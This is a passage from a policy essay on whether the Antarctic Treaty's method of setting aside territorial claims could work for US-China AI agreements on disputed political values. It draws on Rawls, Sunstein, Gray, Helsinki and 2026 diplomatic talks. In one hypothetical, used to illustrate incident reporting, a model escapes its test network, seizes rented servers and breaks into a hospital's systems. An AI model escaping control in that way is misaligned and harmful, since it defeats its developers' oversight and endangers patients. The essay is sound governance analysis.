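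Scientific cooperation probably mattered a great deal in the early years, but it looks less important now. If the freeze depended on habits of cooperation, the war in Ukraine should have weakened it. The war has made meetings hostile and led to a biologist's imprisonment, but Russia has still not claimed any territory in Antarctica.

The text hasn't changed because every Consultative Party would have to ratify an amendment to Article IV, and at least one would always refuse. This veto protects the freeze and also blocks the reserves, because it favours whatever is already in place. In 1959 the negotiators put the most important provisions in place first and gave them no end date. But the veto stops only lawful changes. Any government could announce a claim in defiance of the others, so the veto can't be why none has.

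The most plausible explanation is that governments had little to gain from pressing claims to land of such low value, and that Article IV meant they lost nothing by leaving one another alone. If that is right, the freeze has not yet faced its most important test, a large and profitable mineral find in a claimed sector. If low value is the main reason the freeze has lasted, we should expect the claimant to start acting as the sector's owner after such a find. If Article IV and the fear of a scramble matter more, governments would argue bitterly about licences and royalties, as they did in the 1980s, but leave their claims unchanged.

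Historians can look for evidence of what has kept the freeze in place without waiting for an oil strike. British planning papers from June 1982 might show whether anyone considered removing the Argentine stations south of 60°, and why they decided against it. If the planners worried about the treaty and not only about the ice, that would be good evidence that Article IV helped. American papers from 1989 to 1991 could similarly show whether officials thought about making a claim as Soviet power faded, and what put them off.

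## Can a dispute about values be set aside like a claim to land?

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty dealt with a dispute over land. The twelve governments that signed the treaty also disagreed about communism and capitalism, but the treaty didn't need to address either, because the United States could leave a Soviet weather station alone without conceding anything about central planning.

Governments with opposed political values cooperated in Antarctica, but the dispute they formally set aside was about title to land. Anyone who wants to use Article IV as a model for AI agreements has to show that the same approach would work for disputes about values.

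### The governments that could not join

Political values entered the treaty through the rules on who could join. In 1959 the United States did not recognise several Communist governments, including those of mainland China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. In its position paper for the conference, the State Department called it essential to keep out countries that belonged to neither the United Nations nor its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. All four governments were outside both, whereas West Germany and South Korea had joined several agencies. The paper also contains a blunter line, that the treaty should fit American policy on "unrecognized Communist regimes", but it is in brackets in the original, perhaps because officials had not agreed on it.

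The Soviet Union wanted a more open treaty. On 11 May 1959 its ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told Paul Daniels over lunch at the embassy that he did not understand why other interested countries should not join. Daniels replied that the subject was complicated. In his record of the lunch, the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), he noted in parentheses that neither man had mentioned the unrecognised Communist regimes. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two countries still disagreed only about accession and the settlement of disputes. They had more or less settled claims, soldiers and inspection, so between Washington and Moscow, at least, membership was harder to agree on than sovereignty.

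Under Article XIII, any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, and any other state may join if every Consultative Party consents. The wording is neutral about ideology. Communist Poland joined in June 1961, before the treaty was in force, and Czechoslovakia followed a year later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. But Taiwan's government held China's seat at the UN, so mainland China could not join without American consent.

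The negotiators had in a sense set the question of recognition aside too, by adopting the UN's answer instead of giving their own. In 1959 that answer happened to suit Washington. When Romania joined the treaty in September 1971, it complained that a treaty of concern to the whole world should be open to every state. About six weeks later, the UN gave China's seat to Beijing. East Germany entered the UN in 1973, and Discover France's *The Antarctic Treaty Parties* gives 19 November 1974 as the date it joined the treaty. In 1975 East Germany's official gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, printed the clause that had excluded the country until it joined the UN.

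Ideology mattered less over time. North Korea joined in January 1987, four years before it entered the UN, so the United States must have consented. China joined in 1983, twelve years after it could have done so without needing consent, which suggests that the clause was not its only reason for staying out. Excluding China did little harm because the mainland had no Antarctic stations in the 1960s, but an AI agreement that excluded one of the two leading AI powers would be close to useless.

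### What a clause can suspend

Title to land is a legal status that depends on what courts and other governments would accept as proof, and governments can agree to change what counts as proof. Under Article IV, Australia can continue to regard Mirny as Australian and do nothing about it for sixty years without weakening its legal claim.

People can't set aside a dispute about values the way they can a claim to land, because they act on their values. Suppose two sisters inherit a house and disagree about which of them owns the kitchen. They can leave the question open and cook there for years. But if they disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, the question comes up at every meal, and agreeing to reserve their positions won't settle what to cook.

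People also use their values to judge agreements. Someone who believes that citizens have a right to criticise their government has a reason to reject an agreement that helps a government silence them, even if the agreement says that no party gives up its position on free speech. Australia's claim to the coast at Mirny, by contrast, gives nobody a reason to think a catch limit is unjust.

Value disputes are easier to set aside than land claims in one respect. The United States and China can each regulate newspapers in their own way without taking anything from the other, whereas only one state can have sole title to Mirny. Setting a value dispute aside becomes difficult when the two countries need a single rule, or when one country's practice affects the other, as it can when companies export AI products with values built into them.

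A without-prejudice clause could still keep a signature from counting as an admission about free speech, but voters and the officials who had to carry out the agreement could ask whether its terms were right.

### Rawls and the treaty between rivals

The American philosopher John Rawls worked on a domestic version of this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how citizens of a democracy who will never agree about religion or the good life could agree on fair basic rules. He did not think a modus vivendi was good enough.

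Rawls himself uses a treaty to illustrate a modus vivendi. Two states with opposed aims negotiate terms that neither would gain by breaking. Each keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including an interest in being known to keep its word. But both remain ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense, and may do so if circumstances change. Rawls thought Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other in this way, because neither side could win.

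Rawls hoped instead for an *overlapping consensus*, which is agreement on principles that each side endorses for moral reasons of its own. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants people to come to faith freely, and an atheist might support it because he thinks people should run their own lives. A truce could contain the same rule, but it would be in danger if Catholics became a large majority. In an overlapping consensus, a Catholic who thinks forced worship is wrong would have no new reason to force anyone, so Rawls expected this kind of agreement to be more stable.

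Rawls also expected the agreement to grow stronger as citizens lived under it. According to Sandel's (1994) review of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls thought they would acquire virtues such as tolerance and a readiness to meet others halfway, and would come to value its principles. He thought even a truce could develop into a consensus this way.

The Antarctic Treaty began as something very like the treaty Rawls uses to illustrate a modus vivendi, which he thought would last as long as the interests behind it did. The freeze on claims survived the collapse of Soviet power, and this is consistent with his view because the end of the Cold War didn't make Antarctic territory any more valuable.

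It is harder to tell whether the parties have come to value the treaty for moral reasons. It used some moral language from the start, and the United Nations text opens by saying that peaceful use is "in the interest of all mankind". When Uruguay joined in 1980, it declared that it was helping to affirm the principles of peaceful use, free research and the ban on nuclear explosions. In the same declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, Uruguay also mentioned its coastline facing Antarctica and its historic bonds with early expeditions, proposed a new and "definitive" statute for the continent, and reserved its rights. Uruguay may well have believed in the principles, but it was also protecting any claim it might make later.

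Rawls may have underestimated the capacity of self-interest to make people moderate their demands and consider others. Basu's *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* argues for taking that capacity seriously. A possible example is from 1982, when Britain left the Argentine stations south of 60° alone days after a war with Argentina. No shared moral principle seems necessary to explain that.

Rawls's hopes are also hard to extend to governments that differ as much as those of the United States and China. Sandel points out that citizens of democracies disagree about justice as well as religion, for example over hate speech, taxes and capital punishment. A defender of Rawls can answer that these are mostly arguments about how to apply shared principles, since nearly all Americans support free speech in general. That answer is much weaker for Washington and Beijing, whose disagreements include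 how far free speech should limit the state at all. They might still reach an overlapping consensus on something narrower, such as that it is wrong to let a machine start a war.

### Agreeing on the result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, looked for agreement at a lower level than Rawls did. He argued that people in legal disputes who disagree about fundamental principle reach decisions together by agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without offering any larger theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges with opposite theories of what free speech is for can still agree that a newspaper should win its case. The idea is an old one, and Sunstein opened his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with a passage from John Stuart Mill about people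 who differ over their ultimate standard but agree on secondary aims.

Countries could agree on much of the Antarctic Treaty without sharing the same reasons. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported from the 1959 conference that the Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, had "genially" echoed a recommendation by the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that Antarctica should stay out of political conflict and be open to science. Kuznetsov, a Communist, and Herter, a Republican, did not need a common theory of politics to agree on this. Argentina, which feared fallout, and the Soviet Union, which worried about inspection, could both support the same ban on nuclear explosions.

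A judge can leave her deeper views out of a ruling without anyone assuming that she has given them up. Governments in Antarctica could not rely on silence in the same way, so they recorded their disagreement about sovereignty in Article IV instead of just leaving it out of the treaty.

Unlike the treaty parties, a court will also decide a case even when its judges are divided, and the losing side normally has to obey. The parties in Hiroshima could have listed the emperor penguin for any reason, such as a love of penguins or an interest in tourism, but China and Russia still refused. Moving to particulars is useful mainly when people disagree about reasons rather than the result.

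### Gray's defence of the truce

The British philosopher John Gray thinks a modus vivendi is a worthwhile aim in itself. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), quoted at length in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, he distinguishes two liberal ideas of toleration. The first, which he associates with John Locke and Immanuel Kant, treats toleration as a way of pursuing an ideal form of life, with liberal institutions applying universal principles. The second, which he finds in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, treats it as a search for terms on which people with different ways of life can live in peace. Gray prefers the second and thinks many kinds of regime can practise it.

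His argument starts from value pluralism, which a review published by the Hoover Institution explains as the idea that there are many human goods and that some cannot be compared in value. If that is right, one society may prize loyalty and another independence, and both may value something good that no argument can rank. It would then be a mistake to expect reasonable people to agree on one way of life, and peace between different ways of life would be a sensible goal.

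Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, thinks Gray misreads Rawls. On Ferrara's account, the overlapping consensus was an ideal to aim at, or a yardstick for judging real societies, so Rawls could accept that a real society was getting by on a truce. An important disagreement remains between Rawls and Gray, because Rawls thought the basic goods people need don't conflict, whereas Gray thinks they often do.

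Gray has since applied the idea on a larger scale. In *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gardels describes Gray's vision of a new Middle Ages, in which many jurisdictions with clashing ideas of the good life find a modus vivendi.

Gray's account probably fits the Antarctic Treaty better than the other accounts do. Democracies, Communist states and military dictatorships have all taken part, and none had to change its form of government to join. Beck notes that some commentators saw the treaty as a lost opportunity, because it neither internationalised the continent nor resolved the sovereignty problem. Gray could reply that the Americans tried for a full settlement in 1948 and failed.

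In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer points out that people judge peaceful coexistence itself by their own values. A warrior class might prefer to die fighting. Even among more peaceful people, what one group regards as coexistence may seem like interference to another. The fishing commission has had this problem for years, since the sponsors of a marine reserve can see it as protecting shared waters while Russia and China see it as an attempt to control other people's fishing. The ban on military bases has been easier, presumably because everyone roughly agrees on what a military base is.

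Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argued that "any half-decent modus vivendi" would look more liberal than Gray supposed. The treaty gives his argument some support. The Soviet government, though wary of foreign observers at home, accepted free research, published results and unannounced inspection in Antarctica. But Antarctica had no permanent population, and a free exchange of weather data there was unlikely to threaten the Soviet government.

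The treaty parties also set aside a serious value dispute that no clause in the treaty covered, when they kept South Africa in their meetings despite the UN's objections to apartheid. They could argue that apartheid had nothing to do with Antarctic matters such as seals or weather stations. Their critics could answer that treating South Africa as a normal member was itself a judgement about how much apartheid mattered.

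### Lincoln, Douglas and the price of leaving a question open

Sandel makes a general version of the critics' argument. He thinks that whether it is reasonable to set aside a grave moral question depends partly on the right answer to it. One of his examples is abortion, where some liberals want the state to take no view on when human life begins and to let each woman decide. But if the Catholic Church is right about the fetus, that policy permits something morally equivalent to murder. Sandel thinks that there is a good case for abortion rights, but that it has to include an argument that the Church is wrong.

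His other example is the 1858 debate over slavery between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, rivals for a US Senate seat. Douglas wanted the national government to stay neutral and let the people of each territory decide whether to allow slavery. He thought this was the only way to hold the country together. Lincoln replied that a man who sees slavery as wrong can't "logically say he don't care whether a wrong is voted up or voted down". Douglas's neutrality made sense only to someone who had already decided that slavery was not much of a wrong, so it depended on an answer to the question he claimed to leave open.

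A follower of Rawls might say that Douglas's bargain was unacceptable because fair terms have to treat everyone as free and equal citizens, a principle modern Americans regard as settled. Sandel accepts that this argument may work today, but doubts it would have worked in 1858, when the Constitution still required the return of fugitive slaves and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that African Americans were not citizens. Anyone who relied only on the political culture of the time would have had trouble explaining why Lincoln was right.

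France's draft of Article IV was a small example of the problem Sandel describes. It left out the paragraph protecting governments that rejected the claims, so it would have favoured the claimants while appearing to freeze the dispute. Restoring that paragraph was enough to fix this, because governments can take only a few positions on a claim to land and the drafters could protect each of them.

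Congress could not have fixed Douglas's plan by adding a clause saying that nothing in it prejudiced anyone's position on slavery. Lincoln could have gone on saying that slavery was wrong, but slaveholders in the territories could have gone on owning people, and the harm would have continued for as long as the question stayed open. In Antarctica, the activity that continued was mostly meteorology. Mahathir would have objected that preserving colonial claims also took a side, and he had a point, but the claims did not keep anyone in bondage.

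Lincoln's policy resembled a freeze. At the time, he wanted to tolerate slavery where it existed and stop it from spreading, much as Article IV preserves old claims and bars new ones. A ban on slavery in the territories was also a conduct rule that people could support for different reasons, and some white settlers supported it because they did not want to compete with slave labour. But Lincoln insisted on treating slavery as a wrong, and Southern leaders took his policy as a condemnation and a threat. Seven states left the Union between his election in 1860 and his inauguration. Leaving the moral reason out of a rule's text may not help much if its supporters keep giving that reason publicly.

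For AI agreements, this suggests asking what happens to people while governments leave a question open. The United States and China can disagree about surveillance and still keep AI away from nuclear launches, and nobody loses privacy as a result. If they agreed to share software for identifying faces in a crowd without settling how each would use it, their position would be much closer to Douglas's.

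### Shanghai, 1972

Two agreements from the 1970s dealt with political differences directly. Richard Nixon visited China from 21 to 28 February 1972, when the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as China's. His officials had planned a fairly ordinary joint statement. Their first draft, printed in the US State Department's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué, Beijing, October 22-26, 1971* (1971), has blanks for the dates of the trip and the length of the talk with Mao Zedong. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, wanted a franker statement in which each government set out its own views.

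The result was the Shanghai Communiqué. The text in the American Institute in Taiwan's *US Joint Communique 1972* (1972) records that the two sides "expounded their respective positions and attitudes". China's section begins by declaring that where there is oppression there is resistance, and the American section supports individual freedom. The communiqué then sets out some points that both governments accepted. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* lists these points, including progress towards normal relations, less danger of military conflict, and a promise that neither country would seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

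Article IV describes rival positions in neutral legal language, while the communiqué let each government argue for its own. The ideological part needed no without-prejudice clause, because nobody could have read the Chinese paragraphs as an American concession.

Taiwan was harder, because the United States had to say something about it in its own section. It wrote that it "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is only one China, and the choice of that word over "accept" has attracted attention ever since. *Shanghai Communiqué*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, also recounts a late argument about treaties. The draft mentioned American defence treaties with Japan and South Korea but left out the one with Taiwan. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and the diplomat Marshall Green objected that the omission betrayed an ally. On 26 February Henry Kissinger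 and the Chinese diplomat Qiao Guanhua solved the problem by removing every mention of treaties. Rogers and Green had seen much the same danger that the Americans saw in France's draft of Article IV. If a text protects some positions and omits another, it can seem to abandon the one it omits.

The two governments opened full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, and the American defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. The Taiwan dispute continues. Neither government gave up its political ideals because of the communiqué, and neither had promised to. It is hard to know how much the communiqué's form contributed, because both governments also feared the Soviet Union and would probably have found some way to talk.

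The communiqué also contained no inspections, weapons limits or timetable, so officials with opposed values rarely had to agree on a common practice. Stating views separately seems a good way for hostile governments to start working together, but it seems less likely to be enough for detailed rules on AI.

### Helsinki, 1975

The Helsinki Final Act put a disputed value into the agreement itself. Thirty-five states from the Eastern and Western blocs signed it on 1 August 1975, after two years of negotiation. East Germany signed less than nine months after joining the Antarctic Treaty. The Final Act was a political commitment and did not bind its signatories as a treaty would.

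The Communist governments wanted the West to accept the frontiers of Eastern Europe as they had stood since the Second World War. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, they were pleased to get this and agreed to recognise a long list of civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights. In the Helsinki Final Act, reproduced in Religlaw's *Conference on Security Cooperation in Europe*, the states promised to apply its principles to one another "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems". One principle covers human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and another rules out intervention in a state's internal affairs.

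Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which people can endorse while disagreeing about what the phrases require. The Antarctic ban on military bases is fairly particular. The human-rights principle in the Helsinki Final Act was much more abstract. A Soviet official could sign it thinking of rights to jobs and housing, and dismiss complaints about censorship as interference in his country's internal affairs.

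Ordinary citizens then took the abstract words literally. The Center for History and New Media recounts that each East European government published the Final Act at home, and that people across the region petitioned for the rights it listed. In Czechoslovakia this movement included Charter 77, a January 1977 declaration calling on the government to honour its commitments. The authorities responded with harassment and prison sentences, including one for the playwright Václav Havel, so in the short run the Final Act did not protect the people who relied on it.

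Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and Havel became president of Czechoslovakia that December. The Final Act probably helped by giving dissidents a text that their own rulers had signed and giving foreign governments grounds to take up their cases. It is difficult to say how much it helped, because the communist governments also had heavy debts and discontented workers, and by then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unwilling to send tanks to save them.

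Helsinki is both a warning about the limits of Article IV and an argument for a clause like it. The Communist governments signed what they may have regarded as harmless words about values, and their opponents used the signatures as admissions. A without-prejudice clause is meant to prevent that. The Chinese government has good reason to remember what happened, and it would probably want an AI agreement either to leave out human rights or to firmly protect its own position on them.

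For the dissidents, though, the lack of such protection was the Final Act's most useful feature. If the Act had included a clause barring anyone from using it to support or deny a position on human rights, the Soviet Union would still have gained acceptance of its frontiers, but Charter 77 would have had a much weaker text to cite. An American president who offered China a similar clause in an AI agreement could expect criticism in Congress on those grounds.

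## What would an AI agreement that set values aside contain?

An AI agreement modeled on the Antarctic Treaty would contain a without-prejudice clause on political values, a short list of conduct rules, a way to check compliance, and regular meetings. The clause is the unusual part, since most arms control treaties already have the other three.

The list of rules has to be short, because every extra rule gives governments another chance to discover that they disagree about what AI is for. Three rules might do for a start:

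- People decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.
- Governments warn one another about serious AI accidents.
- Developers test their most capable models before release, to see whether the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

A Communist official in Beijing and a Republican senator could support all of these for different reasons, and neither would have to explain why.

Checking compliance would be difficult, since nobody can tell what a computer chip is doing by looking at it. Meetings are easier to arrange and probably matter more than they seem to. Britain and Argentina sent diplomats to talks on Antarctic mining in June 1982, the month their war ended. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a similar habit of talking. So far, their AI talks have depended on trade relations. According to Global Times' *China,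 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials discussed AI in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could have stopped the AI talks too.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing, made the general case for this sort of agreement. It argued that East Asia and the West could work together on AI even where they differ fundamentally. Cooperation doesn't require common principles for every use of AI, so countries can follow their own principles for many uses. People who disagree about abstract values can also sometimes agree on a practical matter, as Sunstein's judges do. The researchers also thought that some apparent disagreements are really misunderstandings.

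The point about leaving areas out is stronger than it looks, because it lets negotiators ignore most of AI policy. The point about practical matters depends heavily on the word "sometimes". The recommendations were mild, such as translating documents and exchanging researchers, so they don't settle what a treaty would have to contain.

### A sample clause

No government appears to have proposed a clause like the one below. It is an illustration, adapted from Article IV.

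> 1. Nothing in this Agreement shall be interpreted as:
>
> (a) a renunciation by any Party of its position on forms of government, freedom of expression, individual rights or the authority of the state;
>
> (b) a limit on any Party's freedom to adopt a different position later;
>
> (c) recognition by any Party of another Party's position on these matters.
>
> 2. No report, inspection, meeting or other act under this Agreement shall be a basis for asserting, supporting or denying any such position.
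>
> 3. This Article does not reduce any Party's obligations under another agreement, and does not prevent anyone from criticising a Party's laws or conduct.
>
> 4. No Party may rely on this Article to avoid a duty elsewhere in this Agreement.

| Part of the clause | Antarctic counterpart | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), no renunciation | Article IV, 1(a), on existing claims | China can sign without conceding that citizens may criticise the state |
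| 1(b), freedom to change | Article IV, 1(b), on a basis of claim | A government keeps its options open |
| 1(c), no recognition | Article IV, 1(c), on other states' claims | The United States can sign without approving of one-party rule |
| 2, acts prove nothing | Article IV, 2, first sentence | Nobody can cite cooperation as an admission |
| None | Article IV, 2, ban on new claims | – |
| 3, other obligations | Article VI, on rights at sea under international law | Human-rights treaties keep their force |
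| 4, no excuses | None | A government can't plead its values when it breaks a rule |

Paragraph 2 would matter less than its Antarctic counterpart, because a hut in Antarctica could help a country win a case about territory, while courts don't award political values. It would still block some arguments. Lawyers treat what governments do as evidence of the law they accept, so if China answered American questions about a censorship system every year, someone could eventually argue that it had accepted foreign governments' right to ask. The sample also leaves out the Antarctic Treaty's phrase "while the present Treaty is in force". That phrase made it unclear what decades of Antarctic activity would prove if the treaty ended.

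The clause has no equivalent of the ban on new claims, because no government could promise to stop making laws about speech the way Australia could promise not to claim any more ice. This is a loss, because the freeze removed the reward for building huts. The clause would protect each government's values but would not reduce its incentive to promote them abroad.

The list of topics in 1(a) would probably cause disagreement immediately. Many Americans and Europeans would object to calling individual rights a "position", as if they were a bargaining stance. The drafters could instead use the Helsinki Final Act's wording, "political, economic or social systems", which is less offensive but vaguer.

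Paragraph 3 is meant to keep the clause from weakening texts like the one Charter 77 relied on. Beijing would probably accept the words about other agreements but want to delete the words about criticism, or balance them with a promise not to interfere in internal affairs. Washington could do without the words about criticism, since a treaty between governments wouldn't silence private citizens anyway. A promise of non-interference would be much harder to get through the Senate.

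### A duty to report serious incidents

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a model that writes software. The model escapes the test network, takes over rented servers in Singapore and breaks into an Ohio hospital's computers before the company notices.

Under a duty to report, the company would tell the Chinese government, which would have, say, 24 hours to send a first notice to a named office in Washington. The notice would state the time, the kind of system, the computers affected and whether the model was still running. The American office would confirm receipt, warn the hospital and send back what it could observe. A fuller account would follow within two months, and officials would review it at their next meeting.

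Nobody in this scenario has to hold an opinion about free speech, but that depends on how the drafters define an incident and what they ask governments to do about it.

| Term | Wording both governments could probably accept | Wording that would reopen the value dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A model broke into computers or escaped its developer's control | A model produced harmful or destabilising content |
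| How serious it was | Deaths, or disruption to power, water, hospitals or payments in another country | A threat to national security or social stability |
| What to report | Time, type of system, effects, whether it continues | Who was using the model and what they typed |
| What the other side does | Confirms receipt and offers technical help | Removes content or punishes the user |
| What a report proves | Nothing about fault or about political systems | A failure to respect human rights |

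"National security" belongs in the right-hand column because governments disagree about what it covers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system under discussion that September was for AI incidents threatening national security. China's National Security Law of 2015 includes the security of the regime. If a foreign chatbot helped people in Shanghai organise a protest, China could therefore treat this as a reportable incident, while the US could see the chatbot as an ordinary product. A list of physical effects would be much less likely to cause this kind of disagreement.

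The narrow definition leaves out some serious harms. If a faulty face-recognition system led the police in one Chinese province to lock up hundreds of innocent people, China would not have to report it, because the harm stayed inside its borders. The same would be true of a faulty American system that harmed only people in the United States. Someone who cares about those prisoners could fairly say that the drafters left out the worst incidents to keep the governments comfortable. The best reply is that the reporting duty, unlike Douglas's bargain over slavery, doesn't make anything worse for the victims, though it doesn't help them either.

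Deliberate acts are also a problem. If a Chinese state agency sent an AI agent to attack a dissident website in California, the agent would be under its operators' control, but it would still have broken into computers, so the wording in the table would require China to report it. No government, including the American one, is going to report its own covert operations. Limiting the duty to accidents would be more honest, though a government could then avoid reporting an accident by privately deciding that it had been deliberate.

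The example also suggests that a clause on political values may not be the protection governments want most. On that Tuesday, China would worry mainly that its report would be a confession, which the hospital could use in a lawsuit and Congress could use to argue for more sanctions. A rule that reports are not admissions of fault would deal with at least the lawsuit. The international rules on air accidents similarly separate the investigation from the question of blame. The Antarctic method of stopping cooperation from counting as evidence therefore seems useful here, but mostly for evidence of fault.

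The best-known model for an agreement about incidents is the one on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed one another and sometimes collided. The two sides could carry it out without discussing communism. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and not aim guns at them in mock attacks. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés, and officers met regularly to go over complaints.

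In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) suggested a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. If a drone boat swerves towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain can't easily tell whether the boat was ordered to swerve or its software failed, so agreed rules of behaviour and a way to ask would both help. Like the 1972 agreement, this one would leave out political differences altogether. It could probably do so because a government can agree to steer its boats safely without conceding anything about how to run a country.

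### What Washington and Beijing have said so far

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to very little about AI in writing, and most of it is an agreement to keep talking. Their clearest rule of conduct, which has no means of verification, is still the one from Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

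In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. American export controls on AI chips were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This is perhaps the closest the two governments have come to setting a dispute aside, though they only left it off the agenda, and it concerns chips rather than values.

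Xi visited Washington later that week and urged safeguards on AI, while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The visit ended with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments' published accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

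"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government evidently felt free not to. The difference is harmless while everyone means the same technology. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a future official who read "SI incidents" that way could decide that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count. Berkowitz also said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that there was no public information about who would staff the channel.

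Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump as calling them "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

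That goes much further than the Lima statement and is less clear. Read literally, it would cover a ship's gun that has two seconds to shoot down a missile. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work.

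The wording on AI quoted from these meetings doesn't mention the two governments' political values, let alone declare that they are being set aside. The nearest thing to a without-prejudice clause is a remark by a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times, that the September trade consultations had followed principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation". Chinese diplomats have used "peaceful coexistence" since the 1950s for a set of principles that includes staying out of other countries' internal affairs. A Chinese official might therefore think the remark already sets values aside, but one spokesman's description of trade talks doesn't bind the United States.

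An agreement on a telephone line doesn't need to mention values, just as agreements on counting missiles didn't. Leaving values out will work less well if the talks expand in the way officials say they want. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called in October for "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An assessment needs a standard for what makes a model acceptable, and China's rules on what chatbots may say make that partly a political question. Once the talks reach that question, a government would have a reason to want something like the sample clause.

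The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a wider agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so it is a weaker test of whether an agreement can set aside their differences over values.

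### What the draft treaties do about politics

Researchers have gone much further than governments. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It sets out the articles of a treaty, with commentary. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of mid-2025 had needed. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, and keep it in a monitored building.

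The United States and China would form an Executive Council that, like the Antarctic system, acts only by consensus. But if waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Antarctic officials have no such power, which is one reason the emperor penguin still lacks special protection.

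The draft's preamble doesn't mention political systems, but it justifies the rules on the grounds that the parties are "alarmed" that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government could therefore join without any view on democracy, but it would have to endorse a frightening and disputed prediction. Negotiators could probably drop the prediction and keep the rules. Scher and colleagues point out that some governments might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment.

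The draft comes closest to Article IV in its treatment of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims the island, so Taiwan's signature would reopen a dispute about sovereignty. The commentary suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections without becoming a party, so that nobody would have to decide Taiwan's status. Taiwan already accepts nuclear safeguards through a similar arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A sentence protecting every government's position on the island would fit well here, and the drafters could copy it almost word for word from the 1959 Antarctic Treaty.

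The limits on research are much harder to separate from values. Governments would ban people from publishing or teaching certain methods for training AI, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers to check compliance. The ban might violate the American constitutional right to free speech. According to the commentary, courts have never settled whether a comparable secrecy rule for nuclear information does. A Chinese researcher might not feel free to report a secret project in an interview, because her own government could sit in.

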